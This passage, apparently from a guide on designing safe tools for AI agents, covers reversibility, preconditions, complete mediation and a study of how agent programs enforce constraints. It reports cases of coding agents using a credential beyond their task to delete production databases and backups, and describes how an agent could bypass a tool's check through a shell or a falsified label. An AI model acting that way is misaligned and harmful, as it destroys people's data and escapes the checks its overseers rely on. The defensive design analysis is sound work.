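| Deleting a table | Restore a backup | The loss of everything added since the backup |
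| Deploying the wrong price | Deploy the previous version | Customers who paid too much or too little |
| Sending an email | No way to reverse it | Recipients have read it |

The column rename is easy to misjudge because the opposite command quickly restores the old name but doesn't bring back a customer who left because they couldn't renew. A source edit can have the same kind of consequence once the company deploys it.

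Reversibility matters because preconditions are likely to be incomplete. If a test later reveals a problem that the check on a source edit missed, the programmer can restore the file, but a mistaken deletion may be permanent. A company could therefore let an agent act after an ordinary precondition check when somebody has tested a way to reverse the action and its consequences. For other actions, it could require a person's approval as well as the check.

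### Two deleted databases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data-security software vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. The count doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many actions they took without incident. Two cases from 2026 show what a precondition would have had to check to prevent the damage.

In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS and the model as Claude Opus. The agent was working on a routine task when it found a credential in the company's code and used it to reach the database. It deleted the backups as well. A precondition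 for deleting a database could have been:

```
the current task names this database
a named person has approved its deletion
a backup exists that the agent cannot delete
```

The wording of the last line matters because a simpler condition, that a backup exists, would have been true just before the accident and so would not have prevented it.

In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test database, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The company's backups preserved only part of the data. The obvious condition is:

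```
environment(database) = test
```

This check works only if the tool reads a label from the database itself and the agent cannot change that label. ToolGate checks its preconditions against a record of facts, and if the agent had entered "test" in such a record, the check would have passed. Also requiring a recent, complete backup would have limited the loss if the label was wrong.

These conditions are easy to write after an accident, but somebody writing them beforehand would have had to pick them out from everything else that might go wrong.

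### Every route to the database

Even if `rename_column` checks every condition discussed so far, those checks apply only when the agent calls it. The agent may also be able to rename the column through a shell that can send commands to the database, or by writing a migration script that runs at the next deployment.

Computer security has a principle for this, called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated it in 1975: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Applied to an agent's tools, it means:

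```
a condition protects an object  only if
    every tool that can change the object enforces the condition
```

A check on one tool doesn't guarantee anything about a file or system that another tool can also reach. An agent can similarly bypass a refactoring engine's refusal by making a free-form edit, but the consequences of bypassing a check on other actions may be harder to reverse. Checking every shell command would be a poor solution, because a command can start any program, and no tool can always determine in advance what a program will do.

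Placing the check at the database is more practical. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a protected subsystem, a set of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data directly. Everything else has to go through specified entry points. Here, `rename_column` would hold the database credential instead of the agent. The agent could keep its shell for other work, but shell commands couldn't access the database.

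Three of their other recommendations also apply:

- **Least privilege.** A program should have only the permissions its job requires. An agent that is writing the half-price change needs a test database, not the production one.
- **Fail-safe defaults.** A system should list what it permits and refuse everything else. If somebody forgets a permitted action, the tool refuses useful work and a user soon notices. If somebody forgets an entry on a list of forbidden actions, the tool allows it and perhaps nobody notices.
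- **Caution about remembered checks.** A system that stores the result of an earlier check has to update it when permissions change. An approval to rename a column on Monday may no longer be valid on Friday.

### Asking, checking and withholding access

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, grade constraints by how firmly a program enforces them:

| Grade | What the program does | Example for the column rename |
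|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Asks the model to comply and doesn't verify that it did | The instructions tell the agent not to rename production columns |
| Code-checked | Tests the constraint, and rejects or repairs a violation | `rename_column` refuses to run without an approval |
| Capability-bound | Gives the model no means of violating it | The agent has no access to the production database |

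A prompt-only constraint fails whenever the model makes the relevant mistake, and a code-checked constraint fails if the check has a bug. Weng and colleagues say that a capability-bound constraint doesn't fail, though this assumes the permissions are set correctly. The PocketOS agent had access that its task apparently didn't require.

The study covered 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. For each one, an AI agent read a description of the program's purpose, but not its code, and worked out which constraints the program needed. A second agent listed the constraints in the code, and a third compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked the results.

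The programs enforced most of the constraints they had. Of 5,017 constraints, 70.5% were code-checked, 7.6% were capability-bound and the rest were prompt-only. But of the 2,699 constraints the programs were expected to need, 63% were unmet, including 15% that were missing altogether and 39% that were only partly covered, for example because a check applied in some cases but not others.

Checks were present before and after the model call in 82% of the places, but only 5.3% satisfied every expected constraint. Programs often tested whether a reply had the right format but not whether it made sense to act on it. `rename_column` could fail the same way if it checked that the new name was legal but not which database it was about to change.

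Capability limits were especially rare. Where the expected constraint called for one, only 25% of the programs' constraints used one, while 40% relied on a code check and 8% on an instruction to the model. Programs were no stricter where the model's reply determined what happened next. Only 6.7% of constraints there used capability limits, compared with 9.8% elsewhere.

Weng and colleagues' percentages measure gaps in the checks, not how often the gaps cause damage, and other researchers might expect somewhat different constraints. The percentages also describe the systems' code, so a company that runs one of these agents with a restricted database account may be better protected than the code suggests.

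Withholding access would also stop the agent from renaming the column when the company wants it renamed. Somebody would then have to rename it by hand or give the agent a tool, such as `rename_column`, that has the access the agent lacks. With such a tool, the database is again only as safe as the conditions the tool checks.
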